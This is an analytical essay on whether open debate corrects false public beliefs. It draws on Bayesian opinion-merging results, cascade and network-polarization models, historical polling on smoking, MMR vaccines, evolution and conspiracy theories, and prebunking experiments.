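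The voters in Condorcet's model also never talk to each other, so his theorem supports voting more directly than it supports debate. Scott Alexander's hope that a slight advantage for truth will add up over many debates relies on the same arithmetic.

### Whether shared evidence brings people together

Suppose instead that people share all their evidence and reason perfectly, but start from very different opinions. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two such people will come to make the same predictions, provided neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

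QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with two people watching a coin. The sceptic begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and the optimist 89%. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the sceptic's estimate is (1 + *k*)/(9 + *n*) and the optimist's is (8 + *k*)/(9 + *n*). If 65 of the first 100 flips are heads, they expect heads 61% and 67% of the time. After 600 flips they differ by about one percentage point. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias like this one.)

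In the general result, *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the two people give to every possible course of events. If *Q* gives zero probability to everything to which *P* gives zero, then the largest difference between their forecasts of any future event shrinks to zero as the evidence accumulates, with probability 1 according to *Q*. If the condition holds in both directions, both people should expect to agree eventually. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Two people will never agree if one is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time, because each will attribute every surprise to chance. According to Parmigiani's summary of the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), rational people who are "not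 too opinionated" will agree, given enough shared data.

Jane Novax, at 80%, is not too opinionated in this sense. But the theorem shows only that people's predictions of future data will converge. They can still disagree about what explains the data. Jane and her brother already agree that the next vaccine study will find no link with autism. She expects this because she thinks drug companies will fake the study, and he expects it because he thinks there is no link.

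Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show how little doubt about the evidence this takes. In their example, two sisters follow a long series of studies, each reporting that a vaccine is safe or that it is harmful. One sister thinks the studies are right 70% of the time, the other 75%. Each is sure of her figure to within a percentage point, except for a tiny chance that the studies are worthless and could come out in any proportion.

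After many thousands of studies, 70% have reported that the vaccine is safe. The first sister expected this percentage if it was safe, so she becomes almost certain that it is. The second expected 75% if it was safe and 25% if it was harmful. She has seen too many studies to attribute the difference to chance, so she concludes that they are worthless and returns to her original opinion. If she began two-thirds sure that the vaccine was safe, she ends two-thirds sure. If 75% of the studies had reported that it was safe, the second sister would have become certain and the first would have learned nothing.

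Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a doubt, however small, can take a form that leads to lasting disagreement. Each sister can be nearly certain beforehand that she will learn the truth and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a more familiar example of evidence becoming less convincing as it accumulates. Finding nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere suggests a faulty detector.

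The result depends on what kind of doubt people have. Agreement survives if they think large departures from the expected pattern are extremely improbable, as they would be under a bell curve, but it can fail if they think such departures are merely unlikely. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when the doubt is small enough, beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate. A real public sees dozens of studies, not millions, so it might never reach the stage at which the sisters' beliefs separate. But Jane's doubt is too large for her to have such a period of agreement. Evidence about how researchers produce the studies, such as an audit by someone she trusts, would help in her case.

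### Copying what others do

People often see what others choose without learning why. Parents may know that most children in a class have had a vaccine but not what each family thought about it. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can mislead even perfectly rational people. An information cascade begins when the choices people have seen outweigh their own information, so they would make the same choice whatever that information was.

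Suppose a new vaccine is worth having, but parents initially think there is a 50% chance that it is. They decide one after another. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier parents' choices but not their impressions.

Ann goes first and follows her impression, so she has a 70% chance of choosing the vaccine. Bob can work out her impression from her choice. If his own agrees with it, he does what she did. If not, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

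- Both accept the vaccine: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%.
- Both refuse it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%.
- One accepts and the other refuses: the remaining 21%.

If Ann and Bob both refused, Carol should refuse too, even if her own impression is favourable. Two refusals are about three times as probable if the vaccine is not worth having as if it is, while her favourable impression is only 2.3 times as probable if the vaccine is worth having as if it is not. Since Carol would refuse whatever her impression, Dan, the next parent, learns nothing from her refusal. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob made opposite choices, their impressions cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first.

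The process therefore restarts until the two parents in a pair agree, and about 25% of sequences end in refusal (19.5/(59.5 + 19.5)). For impressions that are right with probability *p*, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance of a correct cascade as *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. With *p* = 0.7 this is 75%, only five points better than if every parent had decided alone. If the parents could see one another's impressions as well as their choices, later parents would almost certainly get the answer right.

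The model is therefore an argument for discussion. Wrong cascades happen because people keep their reasons to themselves, and parents would prevent them by explaining their choices. Cascades also become less likely when people can show how confident they are, since others learn more from a parent who accepts a vaccine with visible reluctance than from one who simply accepts it.

A cascade is also easy to break. Even if ten thousand parents have refused, their refusals contain no more information than the two that started the cascade. One favourable public report, no more reliable than a single parent's impression, would make the next parent consult her own impression again. This may be why some fashions collapse suddenly. Jane's belief has survived many public reports, so something other than copying must be sustaining it.

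Public information can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose a health agency announces its verdict before Ann chooses, and is right 72% of the time. Everyone should follow the agency, because it is more reliable than any one parent. The public is then right 72% of the time instead of 75%, because no parent's own impression affects a choice. An agency that speaks first helps only if it is considerably more reliable than the people it advises. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following their elders.

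A little irrationality can even help. If Bob slightly overrates his own judgement, and the other parents know this, he follows his own impression when he would otherwise have tossed a coin. His choice then reveals what he thought, and the chance of a correct cascade rises to about 81%. In this model, a stubborn person helps others even when he is wrong, because his choice gives them information that a copied one would not. Mill, by contrast, valued dissenters because they might be right.

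### When less communication helps

In real life, people hear from only some other people. Zollman (2025) describes network epistemology as the study of how the structure of a social network affects the beliefs people acquire, pass on and give up. Its standard model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In it, doctors choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which is in fact slightly better. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better, shares her results with the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The doctors get evidence about the new treatment only when someone uses it, so if an unlucky run of results puts them all off, they never discover the mistake.

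Kevin Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that doctors testing a new treatment can do better when they know less about one another's results. If every doctor hears about the same unlucky trial, they may all abandon the new treatment at once. If news travels slowly, a few will keep using it long enough to find out that it works. But a less connected community takes longer to agree.

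Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) found that reducing communication helps only in some settings of the model. It helps when the question is hard because there are few researchers, the trials are small or the treatments differ little. In easier cases, extra communication does no harm and saves time. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that only results that hold across many settings should guide real policy, and they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". This weakens the case for slowing the spread of ideas, for instance by limiting how often people can share a post. The more defensible lesson is that a community needs some members who keep testing an unpopular idea, which a research funder can pay for without restricting what anyone reads.

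### Distrusting people who disagree

The doctors in Zollman's model believe one another's results. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) changed this one assumption in *Scientific Polarization*. In their version, each doctor is less sure that a result is real when it comes from a colleague whose opinion is far from her own, even though everyone hears all the results, the results are honest, and everyone wants the truth.

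In the model, one doctor reports a result to another. Let *d* be the difference between their confidence in the new treatment, *m* the strength of their mistrust, and *P*(*E*) the probability the second doctor gave to the result before the report. After the report, her probability that the result is real is 1 − min(1, *dm*) × (1 − *P*(*E*)). If the two are equally confident in the treatment, she accepts the report as certain. If *dm* is 1 or more, the report doesn't change her probability.

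Suppose *m* is 2, so doctors ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 50 points or more. One doctor is 60% confident in the new treatment and a colleague is 30% confident. The first doctor tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. Her confidence rises to 88%, but her colleague's rises only to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, yet the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43. If it reaches 50, the colleague will stop learning from her.

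Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the error and 50% split permanently into two camps. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings. The more important result is that no permanent split occurs when *m* is 1 or below, though at 1 agreement takes two or three times as long as without mistrust. A split is possible only when some people ignore others completely. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that discounting neighbours' evidence delays agreement on the truth.

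As in the model that Davies cites, camps form here although nobody is protecting a place in a group. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), by contrast, people wanted to act like their neighbours, and this made them less likely to choose the better action. A secret ballot might help people who are afraid to stand out, but it would not help those who distrust the other side's data. For them, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group review the evidence, with views close enough to both camps for both to listen.

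### Misleading people with true results

Mistrust looks like the problem in that model because everyone in it is honest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added a dishonest participant, a propagandist. Their example is the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and politicians a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. In the model, scientists study the two treatments as before, and politicians do no research. The politicians hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who invents no results but searches all the scientists' work and passes on only the results that happen to favour the worse treatment.

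A propagandist can mislead politicians by passing on only unfavourable results. Suppose that 20 teams each try the new treatment on ten patients, and that politicians know it works either 55% or 45% of the time. The true rate is 55%, but by chance about five of the teams will get an unfavourable result, with fewer than five successes. An average result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 1.22, while an average unfavourable result multiplies them by 0.55. If a politician hears from five teams directly and gets the five unfavourable results from the propagandist, her odds will typically fall to less than a seventh of what they were. She would have to hear directly from 16 of the 20 teams for her odds to typically rise.

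In the simulations, the politicians often became almost certain of the falsehood while the scientists reached the truth. More research did not necessarily help, because extra small studies gave the propagandist more chance results to choose from. Larger studies did help. If the same 200 patients were split between two trials of 100, hearing from just one of the two teams would usually be enough.

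The propagandist can also run his own trials and publish only the ones he likes. This works best when each trial is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and one patient per trial, he could publish around 450 genuine failures and no successes. But sharing other people's results is cheaper and harder to detect, and in many settings it works better.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round. The politicians still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and in many settings more slowly than when he picked two results at random. Premise 2 of the case for free discussion is that people should hear the arguments on both sides. The politicians in this model do hear both sides, but equal coverage slows their learning because it hides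 how much more evidence one side has.

The politicians naively treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample, although someone who knew how he chose them would learn almost nothing from another unfavourable one. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that politicians might learn to allow for this. But that means distrusting a source, and in the other model the public splits because people distrust those who disagree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall propose a better rule, being wary of any source whose results persistently differ from most other people's, whatever that source believes. The rule would count against both a tobacco lobbyist and Jane's favourite websites. Jane could reject the rule only by supposing that most researchers are dishonest.

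### Which departures do the most harm

Chance mistakes do little harm by themselves because large groups average them out. Even extreme differences in starting opinion can shrink quickly when people watch flips of the same coin. The serious failures occur when information gets lost or distorted as it passes from one person to another. These failures can occur even when everyone reasons well, so making individuals more rational is not enough to make a public reliable.

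Copying is probably the least serious of these failures, since a small amount of new information can undo it. Distrust lasts longer, but part of the public usually still believes the truth. Selection is potentially the worst, because it can make a whole audience confident of something false even when the evidence against it is in published journals. This ranking depends on the models' settings, and nobody has measured most of those for a real dispute such as the one over vaccines.

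Most of the remedies drawn from the models would add information rather than remove it. People could give reasons along with their choices, researchers could run larger trials and publish all of them, and neutral reviewers could combine the results. The strongest case for restricting information comes from the propagandist model, since the politicians' beliefs were usually accurate when he was absent. But a ban on false claims would not stop him, because everything he shares is true. Officials would have to suppress true results that they judged misleading, which would mean choosing the public's evidence themselves. If they had picked the wrong treatment, they would mislead the public as the propagandist does, with no rival source to expose them. A rule that every trial must be published avoids this, because nobody has to decide in advance which treatment is better.

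## The historical record of open debate

Historians can't remove debate from a real country to see what changes, as a researcher can in a model, so they rely on rougher evidence. They need surveys that ask the same question over decades, because a single poll shows only how many people held a false belief at the time. They also need to compare the results with those from countries that restrict debate, since a false belief that fades in the United States might have faded without any argument. Good surveys from such countries are scarce, and people who fear their government may not tell a pollster what they think.

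Even a long series of polls can't show by itself why a belief became less common. Schools may have taught something new, a law may have changed what people see every day, or the believers may have died. Suppose 60% of adults hold a false belief, and over twenty years a quarter of all adults die and are replaced by young people who never adopt it. The share of believers falls to 45%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Debate could still have caused the decline if the young rejected the belief because they had heard the arguments against it, but they may never have heard of the belief at all.

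### Conspiracy beliefs since the 1960s

In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) repeated 37 questions about conspiracy theories that pollsters had asked national samples of Americans since 1966. They asked them again in 2020 and 2021, in the same words. Belief had risen significantly for six theories and fallen for 15, with no clear change for the other 16. On average it had fallen by almost four percentage points. Yet most Americans think that conspiracy theories are "out of control", and most blame the internet.

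| Theory | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to hold American hostages until after the 1980 election | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |
| Martin Luther King's assassination was part of a larger conspiracy | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) |
| The medical establishment is hiding the dangers of vaccines | 30% (2020) | 29% (2021) |
| The government faked the Moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
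| More than one person was responsible for killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |

Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 did not gain believers during the pandemic. The share of Americans who called themselves QAnon believers was 5% in 2019 and 6% in 2021. Uscinski and colleagues compared belief in conspiracy theories in 2016 with belief in 2018 across six European countries. They found one increase in 35 comparisons, in Holocaust denial in Sweden, which rose from 1% to 3%. Americans were no more likely to suspect conspiracies in general in 2021 than in 2012.

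These results are evidence against the fear that free speech online is steadily making the public more credulous, but they are weaker evidence that debate corrects people. Pollsters tend to ask about a theory while it is in the news, so belief is likely to be lower when they ask again years later. In October 1995, the month of O.J. Simpson's acquittal, 34% of Americans thought the police had conspired to frame him, compared with 11% in 2021. Many of the people in the second poll had probably not thought about the case for years, if ever.

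Some of the theories were not clearly irrational, either. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy and King were both probably killed as a result of conspiracies. All seven countries also allowed open debate, so the surveys can't show whether a more restrictive country would have done better or worse.

### When an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, open debate can fail to change minds even in science, where it should work well because scientists are trained to judge evidence and have to answer their critics.

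In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea. They compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar fields whose leading scientist had survived. After a death, the dead scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited.

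Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists in their own fields. The scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Even after a scientist died, fewer outsiders seemed to enter fields where her collaborators held influential positions, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

This is evidence that people are replaced, but not that the survivors refused to change their minds. The researchers counted papers and grants, which don't show what anyone believed, and the dead scientists' ideas were not necessarily wrong. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies of major scientific revolutions found little sign that older scientists accepted the new theory more slowly than younger ones. Planck may therefore have been wrong about the major discoveries he had in mind, where the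 evidence is hard to ignore, but closer to the truth about everyday research.

Restricting scientific debate can do far more damage than deference to a famous colleague. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the idea of genes. Soviet geneticists could not work freely again until the mid-1960s, by which time biologists elsewhere had worked out the structure of DNA and deciphered much of the genetic code. One case can't settle the matter, but it allows a comparison between restricted and open debate, which the opinion polls do not.

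### Smoking

By the early 1950s, British and American researchers had shown that cigarette smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer. Not all experts accepted that smoking was the cause. Blum (2014) quotes a March 1955 review in the *American Journal of Public Health* of a surgeon's book on the subject. The reviewer said that the causal link "is not proved" and that he would shelve the book with his non-science titles.

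In a January 1954 Gallup poll, 83% of Americans said they had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed it.

| Year | Thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Had smoked in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 41% | 45% |
| 1957 | 50% | 42% |
| 1958 | 44% | not asked |
| 1960 | 50% | not asked |
| 1969 | 70% | 40% |
| 1972 | 70% | 43% |
| 1981 | 83% | 35% |
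| 1990 | 94% | 27% |

Belief that smoking was harmful rose after a widely publicised report in 1957 but had fallen back a year later, much as the effects of fact-checks fade in experiments. The cigarette companies were also arguing their side. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the six largest American manufacturers set up a research committee in 1954 that gave well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence.

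The largest recorded rise in the belief that smoking causes lung cancer came between 1960 and 1969. Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* sets the polls beside the main events of the period. In 1964 an expert committee reported to the US Surgeon General that smoking was dangerous, and in 1965 Congress required a warning on every packet. Gallup's table has no lung cancer results between 1960 and 1969, so it cannot separate the effect of the report from that of the warning. Both informed people, though companies were also legally required to print the warning. Congress did not take cigarette advertisements off radio and television until 1971, when seven in ten Americans already believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

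Generational change cannot explain all of this rise. Suppose a third of the adults in the 1969 poll had been too young for the 1954 one. If all of them accepted the link and older people had not changed their minds, the total would have been about 61%. Gallup's table gives 70% for 1969, though Blizzard gives 64%. The young were surely not unanimous, so many older people must have changed their minds.

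Their behaviour changed much later. Between 1954 and 1972, the share of Americans who believed in the link rose by 29 points, while the share who smoked fell by only two. Smoking began its long decline only after 1972. Blizzard suggests that restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places may have contributed more to this decline than education did. The timing fits, but people had also been absorbing the dangers for years, and most smokers find it hard to stop. In Gallup's 1999 poll, 76% of smokers wanted to give up.

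It took about twenty years from the first strong studies for a large majority to accept that smoking causes cancer, and about forty for nearly everyone to do so. The delay led to many early deaths, but it is impossible to say exactly how many. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports an estimate that tobacco control prevented 8 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012, or 31% of those that would otherwise have occurred. That implies about 18 million people still died early. Many of them knew the risk and were addicted, so false beliefs did not cause all of these deaths. But tobacco control prevented only 11% of early deaths in the first decade, compared with 48% in the last, and faster action would have saved many more people.

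*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* describes a 2006 ruling in which a federal judge ordered tobacco companies to admit publicly that they had deceived people for decades. The companies appealed for years, and the first of these advertisements did not appear on prime-time television and in newspapers until November 2017, when very few Americans still needed the information.

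### Vaccines and autism

The belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism spread after February 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper about 12 children in *The Lancet*. Among scientists, the correction took only a few years. Other researchers soon tested the idea in far larger groups, and a World Health Organization committee rejected it in 2002. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

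Public beliefs have not followed the same course. In May 2026, KFF found that 66% of American adults had heard the false claim that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. Far more people have heard this claim than firmly believe it, as was the case in 1954 with the true claim about smoking.

Uscinski and colleagues found no growth in suspicion of vaccines between 2020 and 2021, but more recent surveys suggest that opinion has moved away from the evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public not highly knowledgeable about safety of MMR vaccine* reports that 90% of adults would have recommended the MMR vaccine for a child in their household in November 2024. That figure had fallen to 82% in a survey taken after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary. Most people still thought that vaccines do not cause autism, but the share who thought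 so was significantly lower than in recent years. Many were unsure whether Kennedy recommended vaccinating children against measles.

In another poll, conducted in March 2026, 46% of adults chose the statement that the facts about vaccines "are still up for debate" and that enforcing vaccination does damage, while 39% chose the statement that the science is clear and that questioning it does damage. The Independent's *Nearly half of Americans hold some form of vaccine skepticism, poll finds* (2026) treats the first group as sceptics. But each option combined a claim about science with a claim about policy, so a person who fully accepts the science but dislikes compulsion had no good answer to choose.

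These polls cannot show that Kennedy or the CDC's revised web page caused the change. Social media may also have contributed. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation* reports that people who regularly use social media or AI for health information are more likely to accept vaccine myths, though this may be because people who already distrust doctors look for information elsewhere. The politics of the dispute has clearly changed, because some of the claim's supporters have been running the government since 2025, after two decades in which they mostly argued against it. Nyhan's explanation of the birth-certificate rumour applies here too, since a correction may not last if people keep hearing the claim from politicians they trust.

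After 28 years, researchers have corrected the scientific claim, but the public is still divided and the false belief may be spreading. KFF reports that American childhood vaccination rates are falling while measles cases rise. Fear of autism is only one reason parents refuse or delay vaccines, so no one can say how many of the measles cases it caused. But the people harmed are largely children, who took no part in the debate.

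### Evolution

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and most biologists accepted within a few decades that species have common ancestors. The American public took much longer. *Evolution is now accepted by a majority of Americans* (2021) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jon Miller and colleagues of 35 years of surveys. From 1985 to 2010, about as many Americans accepted evolution as rejected it. Acceptance then rose, and in 2016, 157 years after Darwin's book, it became the majority view.

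Miller and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of accepting evolution were understanding science, taking college science courses and having a degree. Almost twice as many Americans had degrees in 2018 as in 1988. Religion mattered too. The National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution, quotes the researchers as expecting acceptance to keep growing moderately as more Americans become non-religious and fewer believers regard scripture as free from error.

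The rise in acceptance of evolution seems to owe more to schooling and generational change than to public argument, although a biology course consists largely of reasons and evidence. Acceptance also rose among people with the most fundamentalist religious views, who were the least likely to be persuaded, from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019. Some of them may have changed their minds, but the two figures describe different people, so the younger ones may have accepted evolution all along.

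For much of this period, the debate was not fully open. In the 1920s, several southern states protected a false belief from argument by banning the teaching of evolution, and the Supreme Court did not strike down such a law until 1968.

Party loyalty has since become part of the dispute over evolution. The University of Michigan reports that 83% of liberal Democrats accepted evolution in 2019, compared with 34% of conservative Republicans.

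The delay probably did far less harm than the one over smoking. It left many pupils with a poor understanding of biology, but a patient can take the right antibiotic without believing that humans and apes share an ancestor. The error may have lasted so long partly because the people who held it seldom suffered for it. By contrast, 45% of Americans told Gallup in 1999 that smoking had caused serious health problems in their own family. In a poll by the Associated Press (2014) and the research firm GfK, only 4% doubted that smoking causes cancer, while doubts about evolution and the age of the Earth were much more common. The pollsters found that people were less confident of scientific ideas that were further from their own experience.

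### Six centuries of antisemitism

Some hostile beliefs seem to last far longer than any of these. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in 1348–50, people in many German towns accused the Jews of causing it and murdered them, while other towns left them alone. Voigtländer and Voth compared these towns' later histories in *Persecution Perpetuated*. Towns that had attacked Jews during the plague had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. After 1933 they deported a larger share of their Jewish residents, and their inhabitants wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

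This study is strong evidence that hostility can survive locally for some 600 years, but it is a poor test of open debate, because for most of that time rulers and churches controlled what Germans could publish, and Jews had little chance to answer accusations as equals. The study also mostly measures behaviour, which depends on leaders and opportunities as well as on beliefs.

It also compares towns with one another, so it cannot show whether antisemitism as a whole rose or fell. Suppose the share of residents hostile to Jews had fallen from 60% to 30% in towns with a medieval pogrom, and from 40% to 20% in the others. A medieval pogrom would still predict greater hostility, even though hostility had halved everywhere.

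The link with the past was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. Merchants who dealt with strangers may have found reasons to doubt what their grandparents had told them, or may have had more to lose by driving customers away. Immigration could weaken the link without changing anyone's mind, by bringing in people whose families had never held the belief. Voigtländer and Voth also use surveys from the 1990s and 2000s that asked Germans questions such as whether they would mind a Jew marrying into their family. These surveys come closer to measuring belief, and they date from a period when Germans could debate the subject much more freely.

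### Rauch's rules for checking claims

The American journalist Jonathan Rauch argues in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2018) that debate corrects some errors and not others because free speech gives a society many opinions but no way to choose between them. He gives the example of Americans who believe that Elvis Presley is alive. Someone has to decide whether the government should send Presley a pension cheque, and a society needs a way to settle who that should be.

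Rauch's answer is a network of institutions, such as universities, scientific journals, courts and newspapers, that check claims under shared rules. The Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth* describes the two main rules: "no one gets the final say", so every conclusion stays open to criticism, and "no one has personal authority", so a claim has to pass the same checks whoever makes it. Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C, for example, still had to be tested even though he had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry. In a passage quoted by Merion West, Rauch says that members of these institutions can be biased as long as their biases differ, so that each notices the others' mistakes.

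The history of smoking fits this account fairly well. In the 1950s Americans had free speech and nearly all of them had heard the claim that smoking causes cancer, but belief in it hardly changed between 1957 and 1960. Belief rose by 20 points in the decade when an official committee weighed the evidence and published its verdict. This doesn't prove the account, because other things changed in the 1960s too. The tobacco companies showed that an interested party can imitate the institutions Rauch describes, by setting up a committee that paid for research and called for more of it. The courts eventually exposed the deception, but only half a century later.

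The other two histories, of evolution and vaccines, show a limit to the thesis, because scientific institutions settled those questions long before the public did. Rauch's rules explain how a society reaches a well-tested answer, but people still have to hear it and trust those who give it. Schools and colleges seem to be much of the reason that happened with evolution.

Even scientists do not follow the rules perfectly. If outsiders stay out of a field until its leading figure dies, she has a kind of personal authority that the second rule forbids. Rauch could reply that the rules describe how institutions should work, and that institutions correct errors to the extent that they follow the rules. That is reasonable, but it risks making the thesis impossible to refute, since anyone could blame a failure on broken rules. To test the thesis fairly, historians would have to judge how well an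 institution follows the rules before they know whether it got the answer right.

The CDC's change of position on autism is a hard test for Rauch's system, because one of the institutions that people rely on for checked information now contradicts most of the others. The first rule allows for this, since other bodies can keep criticising the CDC, and many people seem willing to listen to them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, 35% of respondents said they would accept the advice of the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, if the two bodies disagreed on vaccine safety, while 16% chose the CDC and about half chose neither. *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (Hamel and Kearney, 2026) reports that by January 2026 fewer than half of American adults had confidence in federal health agencies to recommend childhood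 vaccines. Some of that distrust may be a reasonable response to the agencies' recent conduct, but it will also make it harder for the agencies to correct anyone if they return to the evidence.

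## What protective interventions achieve

Open debate took about forty years to convince nearly all Americans that smoking causes cancer. Supporters of protective interventions hope to prevent harm sooner. An intervention can reduce exposure (how many people come across a claim), belief (how many accept it, and how firmly) or harm (the damage that results), and it can reduce one of these without changing the others.

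Suppose a website deletes most posts claiming that vaccines cause autism, so a mother sees two a month instead of ten. This cuts her exposure by 80%, but she will still believe the claim if two posts are enough to convince her. A school that admits only vaccinated children may prevent measles without changing what she reads or believes. Websites record reposts automatically but have no record of what people believe, so researchers know more about exposure than about belief or harm.

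### Prebunking

Prebunking, or warning people in advance about misleading messages, is the mildest measure researchers have tested on a large scale. They usually show people a harmless example and explain what is wrong with it. Recent versions mostly teach people to spot techniques that many false claims share, so that nobody has to predict the next rumour or decide who is right about it.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten made-up social media posts, about half of which used the technique. The table gives the standardised effect of each video on how well people distinguished the manipulative posts from the others.

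| Technique | Recognising it | Deciding which posts to trust | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Contradictory arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People learned to recognise the techniques, but this had much less effect on what they trusted or wanted to share.

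Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers and a group of similar users who had not seen the videos answered a one-question quiz. It showed them a headline, such as one presenting better schools and less street crime as alternatives, and asked which technique it used. The researchers collected 22,632 answers. If half the control group had answered correctly, the effect would mean about 54% or 55% of viewers did. The effect was just below the minimum size the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. The quiz did not test whether viewers became less likely to believe or share anything false.

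A later trial on Instagram produced a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed young British adults a 19-second advertisement about scaremongering that included an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. In a quiz with two possible answers, 60% of people in the advertisement group recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

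These results are less convincing than they look. Only about 1% of users answered the one-question quiz, and the control group scored worse than chance. The researchers could not assign users to the groups fully at random, and in the advertisement group they quizzed only people who had watched at least half the video. A gap that stays the same for five months could mean that the lesson lasted, or that the people who watched the video would have done better on the quiz anyway.

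Prebunking a technique has an advantage over labels and removals because it does not depend on the authorities being right. Someone who has learned to recognize scaremongering can spot it in a government announcement. Van der Linden and colleagues note that officials use scare tactics too, and mention unproven claims by President Trump and his health secretary that the painkiller Tylenol is linked to autism.

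### Doubting true news as well

People who can spot manipulation may still misjudge whether a headline is true, because true headlines can be manipulative and false ones can be calm and well written. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a prebunking video about emotional manipulation on 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false stories. The video helped people spot manipulation but made them no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Adding a reminder to think about accuracy did make them better at this, because they believed more of the true headlines.

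A warning can make people's beliefs less accurate overall. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, of which 95 are true, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. A warning then makes her more suspicious of all headlines, and both figures fall by 10 percentage points. On average, she now believes 1.5 false headlines instead of 2, but only 66.5 true ones instead of 76. Her total number of mistakes rises from 21 to 30, but a researcher who asked her only about the false headlines would conclude that the warning had worked.

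In experiments in the United States and Poland, researchers tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news stories about misinformation. Most of these made people doubt false claims, but many also made them doubt true ones. When the researchers contacted the American participants again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

Psychologists have argued over whether prebunking has the same side effect. Much of the argument concerns *Bad News*, an online game in which players gain followers by spreading fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the experiments on the game, distinguishing between the ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to answer "false". *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that in all but two cases they found players had become more suspicious but no more discerning.

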